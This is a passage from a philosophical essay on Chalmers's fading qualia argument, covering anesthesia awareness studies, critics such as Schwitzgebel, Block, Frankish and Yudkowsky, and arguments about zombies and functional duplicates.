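That prediction is close to Pylyshyn's 1980 scenario, in which the person goes on talking but gradually stops meaning anything. Pylyshyn specified that each chip would have the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced, so his case is closer to Chalmers's series than Searle's is. Pylyshyn's case also requires only a loss of thought, so Chalmers couldn't object that the patient has acquired new beliefs with nothing to support them. He could still object that it makes meaning depend arbitrarily on material.

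Pylyshyn brings the problem back by adding that the words would become, for the speaker, just noises caused by the circuits. If this means that the speaker notices the change, then the speaker has a new and alarming thought, and the no-room reply applies again. It is better to assume that the speaker notices nothing. A late member of the series who said "I see red" would then be neither lying nor mistaken, because the words would no longer express a judgment.

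### Reading calm and protest

An observer who wants to know whether the patient is all right has to keep three cases apart:

| Case | What the subject judges | What others hear | What could help the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's patient | "I am going blind", which is true | calm | another way for him to signal, or evidence from inside his brain |
| Joe | "The colors are vivid", which is false | calm | evidence that doesn't depend on his judgments |
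| A machine that may feel nothing | perhaps nothing | protest | knowing what produces the words |

A patient like Searle's doesn't control his voice, so its calm doesn't show that he is fine. Giving him another way to signal might reveal the truth. But Chalmers's Joe would sincerely use any new signal to say that everything was fine. His calm is good evidence of what he thinks, but poor evidence of what he feels.

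The opposite problem is that a system might complain without feeling anything. Searle imagines a machine with a silicon brain that says it fell in love at first sight, though it has no more feeling than a tape recorder. Such a machine could just as well say that it was going blind. People ignore a recorded scream because they know it was copied from someone else. They can't dismiss a functional duplicate's complaint so quickly, because it comes from the same organization that makes a person complain. This doesn't settle how strong the complaint is as evidence.

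If the patient says aloud halfway through the replacement series that colors have gone dull, and the original person would not have said so, some chip is faulty and the surgeon should stop. But the protest alone doesn't show whether the chip dulled the patient's colors or only made him say they were dull.

### Patients who can move one hand

Anesthesia provides real cases of people who are conscious and can't show it. In many operations the anesthetist gives one drug to remove consciousness and another to paralyze the muscles. If the first dose is too low, the patient may wake up unable to move. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, cites a British national audit that found accidental awareness in about 1 in 8,000 cases with a paralyzing drug, compared with 1 in 136,000 without one. Patients found the paralysis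 more distressing than any pain and described feeling entombed, and some later developed post-traumatic stress disorder. These patients are much like Searle's paralyzed patient, except that they recovered and could describe what had happened.

The review *General Anesthesia* points out that other patients may be conscious during an operation and forget it, so asking them afterward misses many episodes. The isolated forearm technique, which the anesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, can detect some of these episodes as they happen. Before giving the paralyzing drug, the anesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm so the drug can't reach the hand. A conscious patient can then squeeze someone's hand when asked.

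In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues reported using the technique on 260 adults at six sites, just after doctors had inserted a breathing tube. Twelve patients, or 4.6 percent, responded to the command, and five of them squeezed again to signal pain. The researchers later questioned 253 of the participants, and none explicitly remembered anything from the operation.

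The responders were younger on average than the others. *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022) followed this up with 338 people aged 18 to 40. Of these, 37 (11 percent) responded, with a higher rate among women (13 percent) than men (6 percent). About half of the responders indicated that they were in pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). Nobody remembered the commands, though one participant clearly recalled the surgery.

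A hand can also move for no particular reason, so Lennertz and colleagues compared commands with nonsense statements. Thirteen people moved after a command but not after nonsense, and four did the reverse. The difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049), so some of the movements may not have been answers. A second squeeze to report pain is harder to explain as a twitch. Even so, *Making brain monitoring routine* notes that it is not settled what these episodes show about the patient's experience.

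Pandit adds that patients rarely use the free hand to get anyone's attention. They lie still during surgery, then move their fingers when someone asks them to. They could be lying still because they are comfortable or because they are too drowsy to move without a prompt, so silence is hard to interpret even when a patient has a way to protest.

A failure to respond is not good evidence of unconsciousness either. In experiments described in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave 39 healthy men an anesthetic drug until they stopped responding, and studied 37 men during sleep. They woke the men and immediately interviewed them about the period just before waking. Most had been having experiences generated by their own minds while unresponsive.

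These studies support Searle's point about behavior, since a person can apparently be in pain while giving no outward sign of it. They don't support his claim that functional role is irrelevant. The paralyzing drug stops nerves from moving muscles, but the brain of a patient who understands "squeeze my hand" still works differently from the brain of someone who is fully unconscious. The patients are also silent, and none of them involuntarily says "I'm comfortable" while trying to scream.

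If every chip did exactly what its neuron had done, Searle's patient couldn't use an unaltered arm to protest. Suppose the surgeon left the nerves to one arm untouched and asked for a thumbs-up if all was well. The neurons controlling that arm would receive the same signals as before the operation, so the thumb would go up.

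## The view that introspection would be fooled by the new parts

Joe would also say that all was well, and he would mean it. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience never faded, because a rational being could not be so wrong about it. Some critics accept everything except that last step. They say that if silicon doesn't support experience, we should expect Joe to be mistaken, because the chips would send the rest of his brain the same signals as the neurons did.

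### Doubting Robot and believing Joe

The argument ought to persuade people who don't yet accept its conclusion. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2024) asks what such people can consistently believe. They suspect that brain chemistry matters, and they haven't decided whether Robot is conscious. When asked, Robot answers "Yes, of course!", but undecided readers can't count this as evidence, because anyone who did would already think Robot was conscious and wouldn't need the thought experiment.

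Schwitzgebel numbers the series from Entity 0, the original person, through Entity 1, which has one chip, to Entity N, which is Robot. Entity N-1 has a single living neuron left, and it would be odd to believe its reports while distrusting Robot's. But if experience fades, it has presumably gone long before Entity N-1, so he picks two entities close together and nearer the middle. Entity J is far enough along that it presumably feels nothing if Robot feels nothing. Entity I, slightly earlier, might still have some faint experience.

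Suppose, to have some numbers, that J is 62 percent silicon and I is 60 percent. A reader who distrusts Robot should distrust J for the same reason. Entity I is nearly identical to J and praises the red uniforms in the same words, so why believe it? One could start from the original person and extend trust along the series toward Robot, or start from Robot and extend distrust back toward the person. Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the setup that favors either direction or shows how far to go. (He and David Billy Udell had made a similar objection to the philosopher Susan Schneider's chip test for consciousness.)

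This is the audience problem, and it would remain even if introspection were infallible. Someone who thinks introspection can never go wrong can say that Robot's words don't come from introspection, since Robot has nothing to introspect. The question about Entity I is then whether it is really introspecting, which the infallibility of introspection doesn't settle.

Chalmers has a partial answer. One can doubt Robot's reports because Robot may not be conscious, and still think that any conscious being judges its own experience well. Joe is conscious by hypothesis, so this doubt doesn't automatically extend to him, and the two directions are less symmetrical than they look.

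However, the reports of J and I have the same causes, part for part. If J feels nothing, the process behind these reports can produce the sentence "I see vivid red" when no red experience exists. Chalmers's premise implies that the same process produces accurate reports as soon as the system has any experience. The undecided reader's only reason to expect this of a half-silicon system is that it seems to hold for ordinary people. Joe's sensible conversation doesn't help, because Robot is equally sensible. The audience problem doesn't show that the premise is false, but it means the premise needs support from outside the series.

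### A working mechanism with a misleading input

Schwitzgebel also uses a deliberately crude model to explain how Joe could go wrong. In the model, introspection takes place in a single small region in the pineal gland. (An earlier version, in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), put it near the front of the brain.) This region sends a query to the occipital lobe, the visual area at the back of the brain, about whether a red experience is going on there, and forms a judgment from the signal that comes back.

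Now a surgeon replaces the occipital lobe with silicon and leaves the introspective region alone. Suppose that red experience happened in the living lobe but doesn't happen in the silicon one. The silicon lobe is a functional duplicate, so it still sends back the signal the living one would have sent. The introspective region therefore produces the judgment "I am experiencing red", which is false even though the region works perfectly.

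Ordinary vision can fail in the same way. A person with good eyesight looks at a green tree fifty feet away and correctly judges that it is green. Someone then replaces it with a red tree and adds a device that turns the red light green before it reaches the viewer. The viewer will say that the tree is green, and nobody would conclude that the viewer's eyes were faulty.

Perhaps experience depends instead on the introspective region, so that whenever this region represents red, the person experiences red. Then replacing the occipital lobe could not fool anyone. To produce dancing qualia, the surgeon would have to install a silicon backup of the introspective region and switch between the two. Both versions represent red in the same functional way, but by hypothesis they come with different experiences. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience, but the person has no concept or memory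 that could register the change.

Schwitzgebel compares this to seeing one shade of maroon, blinking, and then seeing a slightly different shade. Most people wouldn't notice, because their color concepts and color memory are too coarse. He grants that a change from red to green is far larger, but he thinks the failure to notice it has basically the same explanation.

This comparison is weaker than the one with the tree. A person who misses the change in maroon would probably also struggle to say whether two paint samples shown one after the other match. Their failure to notice goes with a limit on what they can do, just as a dog's poorer experience of color goes with poorer color discrimination. The person with the switch has no such limit and can sort red apples from green ones. Chalmers can fairly say that function and experience change together in the maroon case.

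The tree comparison has a different weakness. People know that the light and the tree can occur separately because they can walk up to a tree and look at it without the device. But nobody can inspect Joe's occipital lobe and find the signal without the experience, so their separability is only an assumption of the model.

The assumption is legitimate within this argument, though. Chalmers asks readers to suppose that silicon doesn't support experience, and then says that an implausible error follows. If the supposition plainly explains why Joe would make that error, the error is no additional reason to reject it. An opponent still has to defend the claim that silicon doesn't support experience, but that claim was already in dispute.

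Schwitzgebel acknowledges that real introspection is surely messier than either version of the model, but he thinks some blend of the two would still give reason to doubt the reports. In his view, the burden is on Chalmers to show otherwise.

### What counts as a malfunction

Chalmers says that Joe is not malfunctioning, because he works exactly as the original person does. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, objects that this depends on what counts as working.

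A pink experience normally leads people to judge that they are seeing pink. Joe's leads him to judge that he is seeing bright red, and he would firmly deny seeing pink, so by that standard his introspection is broken. He is functioning perfectly only by a standard that looks at the pattern of cause and effect and ignores what the states feel like. Block can find no neutral reason to prefer that standard. The obvious reason would be that function determines experience, but that is what the argument is supposed to establish.

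Chalmers could avoid the general term and list the conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception. But the list would have to end with something like "and anything else that has this effect", and Block asks why Joe's condition shouldn't count. He also thinks that nobody can compile such a list by reflecting on everyday life. For example, some patients who are paralyzed on one side insist that they are moving an arm they can see is still. These patients are irrational in some ways, and they fall when they try to walk because they don't realize one leg is paralyzed. But Block says that Joe's reasoning and decision-making could be sound, and that only the link between his experience and his thinking might have failed.

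Mogensen calls the charge of begging the question understandable, but he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument, since something bizarre is plainly going on in Joe's case. One possible repair is to define a malfunction by its other symptoms. People who are badly wrong about their experience usually show it in other ways, such as reasoning poorly, contradicting themselves or falling over. Joe does none of these things. This definition avoids the charge because it doesn't assume that function determines experience. But it is based on how humans go wrong, and all humans have brains made of neurons.

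Block illustrates this difficulty with a theory he doesn't believe. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. The chips contain no microtubules, so if the theory is true, somewhere along the series there will be too few of them for normal experience, and a system like Joe will have dim experience but think it vivid. Block thinks this would not refute Hameroff and Penrose. On their theory, people are right about their experience because microtubule activity causes what they say about it, while Joe is wrong because something else causes him to say the same words.

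Block takes the same line on behalf of his own view, which is that experience depends on something biological, perhaps the way neurons work by both electrical and chemical signals. He admits that this is much vaguer than the microtubule theory. (Hameroff and Penrose might also say that no chip without microtubules could do a neuron's job, and Block is tempted to say the same about his own candidate, but he sets the point aside.)

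Block grants that ordinary life offers no precedent for errors as massive as Joe's, but he doesn't think this counts for much. Suppose someone texts herself "Just ran out of milk" as a reminder to buy more. The text is evidence that she used to have milk. But if the world had come into existence a fraction of a second ago, complete with false traces of a past, the text and every other trace would be misleading. Block says that so much misleading evidence would be unprecedented, but that this doesn't show such a world is impossible.

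The possibility that the world began just now, with false records in it, doesn't undermine Chalmers's argument, because he claims only that Joe is implausible. The microtubule example supports Block better. We have no reason to think the world began just now, but anyone who holds a biological theory of experience already has a reason to expect Joe to be mistaken.

### Experience that never reaches judgment

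Some theories of vision suggest that experience can occur without judgment even in a healthy brain. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that visual experience can arise from local activity at the back of the brain, where groups of neurons pass signals back and forth. On the rival global workspace theory, people consciously see something only when the brain makes the information available to its systems for reasoning, memory and speech. If Lamme is right, a person could have a visual experience without the information reaching those systems, and so be unable to judge or report it.

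Block (2008), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, explained the difficulty of testing this using the example of a module, a part of the mind whose inner workings are sealed off from the rest. It is unclear how anyone could find out whether the states inside it are conscious, because the person can't report them and most evidence about experience comes from reports.

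In his 2023 book, Block argues from experiments by Lamme's group in Amsterdam that perception holds more at any moment than thought can take up. Whether the surplus is conscious is an open question. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues compared brain responses to words that people said they had seen and words they said they hadn't. For about the first 180 milliseconds, the responses in visual areas were large and almost indistinguishable. Dehaene calls the unreported perceptions preconscious. Block replies that some of them may have been conscious, because being able to report something is not what makes it an experience.

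Block also finds support in infants. If the same color keeps flashing on a screen, babies of four to six months stop looking at it, and they look again when the color changes. Block doubts that they would do this without consciously seeing the colors, though he thinks they don't yet have the concepts to make judgments about them. He acknowledges that this argument isn't conclusive. It is fairly weak, since a system could respond less to repeated signals without any experience.

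Researchers disagree about whether experience can be separated from access. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual experience*, thinks that experiments have separated experience from both access and introspection, though he acknowledges that many hold the opposite view. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, describe a split between sensory and cognitive theories, each with supporting data, and propose to reconcile them by rethinking Block's distinction between experience and access.

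Mogensen says that local theories cast doubt on Chalmers's premise, because they allow experience to occur without introspective access and without any pathology. It is less clear that they make Joe's error more believable. In the cases that interest Lamme and Block, a person has an experience and makes no judgment about it. Joe's error is of a different kind, because he judges that he has vivid experiences when he doesn't. The experiences in Lamme and Block's cases are also mostly of things that the person isn't attending to. Chalmers already makes an exception for distraction, but Joe isn't distracted, since he is staring at the uniforms.

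Local theories are more useful to the critics for explaining how introspection could be fooled. If visual experience depends on tissue at the back of the brain, and judgments about it depend on tissue elsewhere, a surgeon could replace the first and leave the second alone. This gives Schwitzgebel's cartoon some anatomical support. If experience instead depends on information being available throughout the brain, it is harder to say where the experience could be lost while everything that depends on the information kept working.

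### Two rules that fit every human case

Suppose that healthy, attentive people really do judge their own experience well. A post on the blog Vacchablogga points out that this supports two different rules equally:

- **The broad rule:** any rational being with no malfunction judges its own experience well.
- **The narrow rule:** any rational being with no malfunction judges its own experience well if it has always been made of the material that humans are made of.

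Chalmers needs the broad rule, because the narrow one doesn't cover Joe. Evidence about people, however strong, would support both rules equally, because every person tested has been made of the usual material. For instance, one could check that people don't describe the same moment as entirely red at noon and entirely blue a minute later, or that those who scream and wince also say they are in pain. Vacchablogga counts such checks as weak evidence that human introspection is reliable.

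Carrying out the operation wouldn't let anyone decide between the rules, since the patient would report no change under either. The only possible exception is the patient, who might have direct evidence of fading as it happened. But Vacchablogga notes that this evidence couldn't survive the operation, because at the end the patient would make the same judgments about what had happened whether or not anything had faded.

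The broad rule may not follow from what it is to be rational, since rational beings can be very wrong about the world. If someone put a woman's brain in a vat last night and fed it the signals it would normally receive from her body, she would be mistaken about nearly everything around her but no less rational than before. Her surroundings can change without affecting her reasoning. Her experience couldn't if function determined it, as Chalmers believes, but the argument can't assume this without being circular. Vacchablogga doesn't treat this as a fatal flaw, because any valid argument starts to look circular if examined long enough, but it does mean that the broad rule isn't obvious.

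### How much simplicity can carry

Chalmers's best reply is that he relies on his proposed law that experience goes with awareness, not on testimony from Joe or anyone else. This law is simpler than one with an extra condition about neurons.

The extra condition also raises many questions, such as how dull red looks at 30 percent silicon, whether it matters more which neurons the surgeon replaces or how many, and whether a cell built in a laboratory from ordinary organic molecules would count as a neuron. On Chalmers's law, none of this matters as long as function stays the same. Critics have no answers yet, and it is hard to see how they could get any if reports never change. Schwitzgebel grants that the replacement series nicely shows how inelegant their view is.

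The appeal to simplicity also fits the kind of claim Chalmers makes. He allows that experience could fade under different laws of nature. The philosopher Adam Pautz has noted that it would then be strange if pure reflection could show that it doesn't fade under the actual ones. Block thinks this is a bigger problem for Michael Tye, who defended a version of the argument in 2018 and, by Block's count, used "plausible" or a variant of it ten times. Chalmers appeals to broadly empirical considerations, such as the simplicity of a law.

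But a preference for simple laws can mislead when the evidence comes from a narrow sample. Someone who had cooled only alcohol and mercury might reasonably conclude that liquids keep shrinking until they freeze, but water expands as it cools below about 4 degrees Celsius. The evidence favored the simple law, which was wrong because the sample couldn't show that the material mattered. For experience, the sample contains only one material, and nobody has an instrument that could detect an exception. Schwitzgebel adds that undecided readers already suspect that nature is inelegant in just this respect, so calling that suspicion inelegant shouldn't change their minds.

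It is also not clear that the critics' law has an extra condition. Block holds that experience is a physical process in the brain, as water is H2O, not awareness plus neurons. On his view, people's judgments match their experience because of how the brain connects the two, much as a fuel gauge matches the level in the tank because of the wiring. Nobody needs a law of nature linking gauges to fuel, or an exception to that law for a gauge wired to a box that imitates a full tank. This is a good reply in principle. But Block hasn't said which process experience is, and until someone does, nobody can tell whether his theory is simpler than its rival.

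If Chalmers's argument rests on simplicity, he may not need Joe. Vacchablogga suggests that he could argue from simplicity directly to organizational invariance. This is mostly right, although the thought experiment makes the drawbacks of rejecting invariance easier to see.

Rejecting the broad rule also raises again the worry that ordinary people may be wrong about their own experience, since evolution would have done nothing to prevent such errors. Vacchablogga concludes that researchers have a practical reason to assume the broad rule, because they can't build a theory of consciousness if they don't know what they are experiencing. But it compares this to developing a drug on an untested assumption because the project would be hopeless otherwise. The assumption may be sensible in the laboratory, but it doesn't give anyone a good reason to take the drug or have their mind uploaded to a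 computer.

Even the practical reason seems to support only the narrow rule, because human researchers need to trust only human introspection. Both sides start by trusting their own introspection without independent proof, and Chalmers is no better placed than his critics to supply it. The critics do have to admit that Joe would trust his own introspection just as confidently and be wrong, which is uncomfortable but doesn't give them a reason to think that they are like Joe.

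Simplicity therefore gives Chalmers a modest advantage, and one can reject his argument without rejecting his conclusion. Schwitzgebel thinks that beings made of other materials could be conscious, for a reason unrelated to introspection. He argues that the universe probably contains many species with sophisticated behavior and very different physical structures, and that it would be remarkable luck if humans were among the few with the right material for experience.

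## Whether a functional duplicate could say everything you say and feel nothing

Joe can exist only if Robot can lack conscious experience, and philosophers took that possibility seriously long before Chalmers described Joe. Some imagined crowds organized like a brain, and others imagined a person's exact physical twin.

### Crowds and twins

Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) describes a human-looking body with a hollow head. Signals from its eyes and ears light lamps inside the head, where tiny people watch the lamps and press buttons that control the body's muscles. Each person follows one simple rule, such as pressing a certain button if a certain lamp comes on while a certain card hangs on the wall. Together the rules reproduce how a real person's states depend on inputs and earlier states. In another version, the people of China do the same job by radio for an artificial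 body.

Block argued that functionalism would be false if a crowd of workers could together be in the functional state of someone in pain while the only pain present was the workers' own. He offered this as a serious doubt, not a proof, and he didn't think unusual materials alone rule out consciousness. In another example, a traveler eats food grown in a region where minute pilots fly ships that imitate elementary particles, until the traveler's whole body consists of such ships. Block thought the traveler would stay conscious because the chemistry and the neurons would go on working as before. So his doubt was about replacing the machinery of the neurons, not about changing the matter they are made of.

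Chalmers applies gradual replacement to the crowd, with tiny people taking over from the neurons one at a time. They then take on each other's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does everything using those records. Chalmers accepts that this system would have the original person's experiences, though the worker would not. Anyone who finds that incredible can argue in reverse that experience began to disappear when the first neuron was replaced.

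Zombies belong to a different argument, which Chalmers uses against materialism:

1. A world physically identical to ours but without experience is conceivable, meaning that careful reflection finds no contradiction in it.
2. A world that is conceivable in this sense is logically possible.
3. If a zombie world is logically possible, the physical facts alone do not guarantee that anyone has experience.
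4. Materialism requires that they do, so materialism is false.

In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers traces such arguments to a gap in what people can know, because no one seems able to deduce a truth about experience from the truths of microphysics. Many materialists accept the gap but reject step 2. They point out that people could once conceive of water that was not H2O, even though water could not have been anything else.

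Block's thought experiment about a crowd of people organized to function like a brain suggests that the right organization is not enough for experience without the right material. A zombie is imagined to have both and still feel nothing, so it gives no reason to think that neurons are more likely than chips to produce experience.

### Why Chalmers still rejects a dark Robot

Chalmers thinks that zombies are logically possible but that a silicon duplicate without experience is naturally impossible. He can hold both views because he believes in psychophysical laws, basic laws of nature that link physical systems to experiences. The zombie world has our physics but lacks those laws. The silicon duplicate would exist under the actual laws, and he thinks that under them experience depends only on functional organization.

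Because Chalmers allows that zombies are possible, he has to explain what entitles him to believe that he is conscious. His zombie twin would hold the same belief and reason as well as he does, by any functional standard, but would be wrong.

### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Chalmers raises the problem himself. He imagines his zombie twin in another universe, writing a long book on consciousness, arguing with zombie materialists and praising deep purples. Most of what the twin says about his own experience is false, and in his world only physical processes can explain why he says it. The same processes occur in Chalmers's brain, so they also explain Chalmers's book, and experience plays no part in the explanation.

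The paradox has four premises:

1. Every physical event that has an explanation has a physical one.
2. Judgments about experience are functional states, so the physical facts settle which judgments people make.
3. The physical facts do not logically settle whether anyone has experience.
4. People know that they are conscious.

The first two imply that these judgments have a purely physical explanation. Given the third, that explanation doesn't involve experience even implicitly. Experience is then irrelevant to explaining why people judge that they have it, which makes the fourth hard to understand.

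A neural explanation of someone's behavior can leave out the word "memory" without making memory irrelevant. The physical facts logically settle the facts about memory, so the explanation already describes memory in other words. Similarly, if a man looks for female company because he is male and unmarried, it's also true that he looks for it because he is a bachelor. Given premise 3, Chalmers can't say the same about experience.

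For most behavior, he accepts the result. A functional state that detects damage explains why someone pulls a hand from a flame. Claims about experience are a harder case. When people know there is water in a glass, the water is normally part of why they believe it. But people might believe in UFOs even if there were none, which is why that belief doesn't look like knowledge.

Some dualists reject premise 1 and hold that the mind acts on neurons. Chalmers doubts that this helps much, since the mind's causal role would explain the judgment, and the felt quality of whatever played that role would still be irrelevant to the explanation. One could reject premise 2 on the ground that a zombie makes no real judgments, but it would be just as surprising that experience is irrelevant to the sounds people make when they talk about it. Materialists reject premise 3, and a few philosophers reject premise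 4. Chalmers keeps all four and tries to show that they are compatible.

### Experience as its own evidence

Critics can turn the puzzle into an objection in two ways. If a judgment is justified by the mechanism that produces it, Chalmers's judgments are no better justified than his twin's, which are unjustified. If knowing about something requires a causal link to it, nobody can know about experiences that cause nothing. Sydney Shoemaker used both arguments in 1975 to defend functionalism.

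One answer, which Chalmers rejects as too weak, is that a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. Under the actual laws, people who judge that they are having a visual experience are usually right, while the twin is usually wrong. Chalmers objects that a reliable connection can always fail, so someone who relied on it alone could never be certain of being conscious, and he thinks that people are certain of it.

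Chalmers's own answer is that having an experience justifies beliefs about it, through a relation he calls acquaintance. Someone who has a red experience therefore has evidence that he is having it, while his zombie twin lacks that evidence, whatever he says. On this view, acquaintance is more basic than belief, since people have many experiences they never form beliefs about. It also doesn't make them infallible, since a distracted person can still misjudge an experience. Critics object that Chalmers would have formed the same belief without the experience. He replies that this doesn't matter, because he does have the experience and therefore has the evidence.

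That is too quick. Suppose a pessimist would believe his train was late whatever the board showed, and today the board shows a delay. He has good evidence that the train is late, but he doesn't believe it because of that evidence, and most philosophers would hesitate to call his belief well founded. Chalmers needs a closer connection between experience and belief than the one between the board and the pessimist's belief.

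Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, starts with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about color but has never seen any. When she first sees a tomato, she learns what red looks like. Chalmers adds a functional twin, Inverted Mary, who sees a tomato and has the experience other people have when they see green things. Both say "so that's what it's like", but they form different beliefs. He concludes that a person can attend to an experience, form a concept that contains its quality, and then think "this experience is like *this*". The experience is part of that belief, so the belief could not have existed without it.

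Another objection, from the philosopher Tim Bayne's *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, is that acquaintance can't deliver the certainty that Chalmers wants. Chalmers admits that other conditions, such as attention, also matter, and nobody can be certain of meeting them. He replies that a person may be unsure whether a belief is fully justified and still rule out having no experience at all. The philosopher Brie Gertler's *Renewed Acquaintance* defends the more modest view that in some introspective judgments the experience is part of the subject's grasp of it, but that this doesn't have the ambitious consequences people often attach to acquaintance.

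### What acquaintance does for Joe

If Joe attends to the faded pink and thinks "this experience is like *this*", he is right, because the pink supplies the content of the thought. He may also be right to call the experience "red", if he means the kind of experience that red things usually cause in him. He still misjudges how vivid the color is, how many shades he sees and how badly his head hurts.

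Joe also has evidence against those judgments. He is as directly acquainted with a tepid pink and a mild twinge as anyone could be, yet he never concludes that the judgments are wrong. The zombie twin at least lacks such evidence, because he has no experiences.

This limits how far Chalmers can rely on acquaintance. The original person's judgment that the red is vivid fits the evidence, but a judgment with the same causes and effects would have occurred if the evidence had been different. On Chalmers's view, the fit comes from the psychophysical laws, not from acquaintance. The original person's vivid experience, which Joe lacks, can justify the claim "I'm not like Joe," but it doesn't show that Joe is naturally impossible. To show that, Chalmers still needs his law that experience goes with awareness.

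### Could anyone know that they were not a duplicate?

Shoemaker drew the stronger conclusion that dark duplicates are impossible. He argued that a dark duplicate would have the same introspective mechanisms as a conscious person, so it would also judge that it had experiences. If such a duplicate were even logically possible, people could not know by introspection that they weren't one. But people do know that they have experiences. Shoemaker allowed inverted qualia, so Robot might see blue where the original person sees red, but it could not lack experience altogether. The same argument counts against the possibility of Joe, since he too would judge that he had normal experiences without having them.

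Block replied in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (1980) that even if a functional duplicate felt nothing, experience could still have effects in people who have it. In the version of the toy machine built from water tanks, the bell stays silent if someone drains tank B. The relay version rings its bell using electric current instead of water, but that doesn't mean the water in the tanks has no effect. Similarly, pain could cause a person to say "it hurts", while something else causes Robot to say it.

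In 1981 Shoemaker answered that introspection would give the same result in both cases, so people could not tell from the inside which kind of state they were in. Block's defenders can accept this and settle for ordinary knowledge. An engineer can know from a float that a tank contains water, even though somebody could build a device that moved the float in a dry tank. This position is sensible for anyone who doesn't insist on certainty, and it fits Block's view that experience is a biological process. It also avoids the paradox of phenomenal judgment, because on this account experience helps cause the judgment. Chalmers can't take this position as long as he accepts that experience might cause nothing.

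### Dennett and the difference that makes no difference

Daniel Dennett thought that people who claim to imagine zombies haven't imagined them in enough detail. In a 1995 paper, he compared removing consciousness while keeping every mental ability to removing health while keeping all the body's functions and powers. He thought that in both cases nothing is left to remove once the functions are in place.

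Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, applies this view to a smaller case. A girl called Betsy is looking for a thimble that is right in front of her eyes, but she hasn't noticed it yet. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that she already sees it and that it has entered her conscious experience. Dennett finds no important difference between this thimble and a child smirking behind her back. An image on the wall of a camera obscura also contains plenty of detail, but the room doesn't see it.

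Dennett dismisses differences like Joe's pink, which would affect nothing that Joe notices, remembers or does. He would conclude that there is no pink and that Joe's colors are as vivid as anyone's, because Dennett thinks vividness consists in effects like these.

Chalmers objects that Dennett relies on two meanings of "seem". Saying that the uniforms seem red to someone can mean that he experiences them as red or that he is disposed to judge that they are red. Dennett explains the judgment and thinks nothing is left to explain. Joe judges that the uniforms are red without experiencing them as red, so describing him won't persuade Dennett, who denies that this is possible.

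### Frankish and the universal illusion

Keith Frankish agrees that judgments about experience need explaining, but he is blunter about the experience itself, which *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) compares to psychokinesis. Faced with people who seem to move objects by thought, a scientist could rewrite physics, look for an explanation in known forces, or work out how the trick is done. Frankish takes the last approach to phenomenal properties, the "what it's like" qualities that introspection appears to find. He thinks the brain has complex physical states that introspection misrepresents as simple, vivid feels.

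An obvious objection is that an illusion is itself an experience, so somebody must be feeling something. Frankish answers that the illusion is a misrepresentation that is not phenomenally conscious either. A person under the illusion has inner representations with a certain content, or dispositions to make certain judgments, and a theorist must explain these functionally.

On Frankish's view, neither Joe nor the original person has phenomenal red, vivid or faded. If function fixes what introspection represents, both are under the same illusion to the same degree, and nothing fades. But Frankish reaches this conclusion by rejecting Chalmers's starting assumption that it is implausible for a healthy, rational being to be massively wrong about its experience. Frankish thinks nearly everyone is wrong about whether experience has phenomenal qualities at all. Anyone who is sure that a headache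 really feels like something will find this harder to accept than the possibility of someone like Joe.

### Yudkowsky on the causes of the words

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave a causal argument against zombies in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008). If a zombie world is possible, he argued, then consciousness isn't what makes philosophers write about consciousness. Their brains would produce claims about an inner life for reasons unrelated to having one, and the claims would just happen to be true. He thought it far more likely that consciousness is among the causes of the writing. In that case, a physical copy of a person would contain the same causes and so would be conscious.

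Chalmers can answer that a psychophysical law guarantees the match between our experiences and what we say about them. Yudkowsky objects that nothing about what we write gives any reason to believe in such a law. Our direct acquaintance with experience is supposed to supply that reason. But the brain that types "I am acquainted with my experience" would type it even without the experience, so the appeal to acquaintance can convince the person who has the experience but not someone reading the claim.

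Yudkowsky also proposed the general principle that we should not expect a change to remove a person's consciousness if it leaves intact the inner causes of their talk about consciousness. He would expect Joe to remain conscious if the chips preserve those causes, but Block disputes whether they do. The chips preserve the causes if these are patterns of signaling, but replace them with something else if they are electrochemical processes, as a relay substitutes current for water. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against zombies, which keep every physical cause, but weaker against Robot, which doesn't.

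### A brain that replays itself

A replacement series can also be used against functionalism. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording every electrical signal in every neuron of a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. An amplifier then forces each neuron to repeat its recorded activity, overriding whatever the other neurons send it. (Neuroscientists have done this with a single connection in a squid, and the next cell's response was almost the same as before.) The woman presses the button again, and the question is whether she also sees green.

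Pylyshyn changed the material of the brain cells but kept the causal connections between them, whereas Gidon and colleagues keep the cells and have an amplifier, rather than neighboring neurons, make each one fire. Next they imagine using light to block every connection between the neurons. This doesn't change the firing, because the amplifier already controls it. Then a surgeon cuts out the visual cortex, and the replay continues in both pieces. If the person still sees green, further cuts should make no difference, and a brain scattered across a continent could have the same experience.

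Many theories of consciousness give no clear reason to reject any of these steps. Gidon and colleagues, for instance, find nothing in global workspace theory that rules out experience in the scattered brain. Integrated information theory, however, ties experience to all of a system's possible causes and effects, which implies that she stops having experiences as soon as the replay begins.

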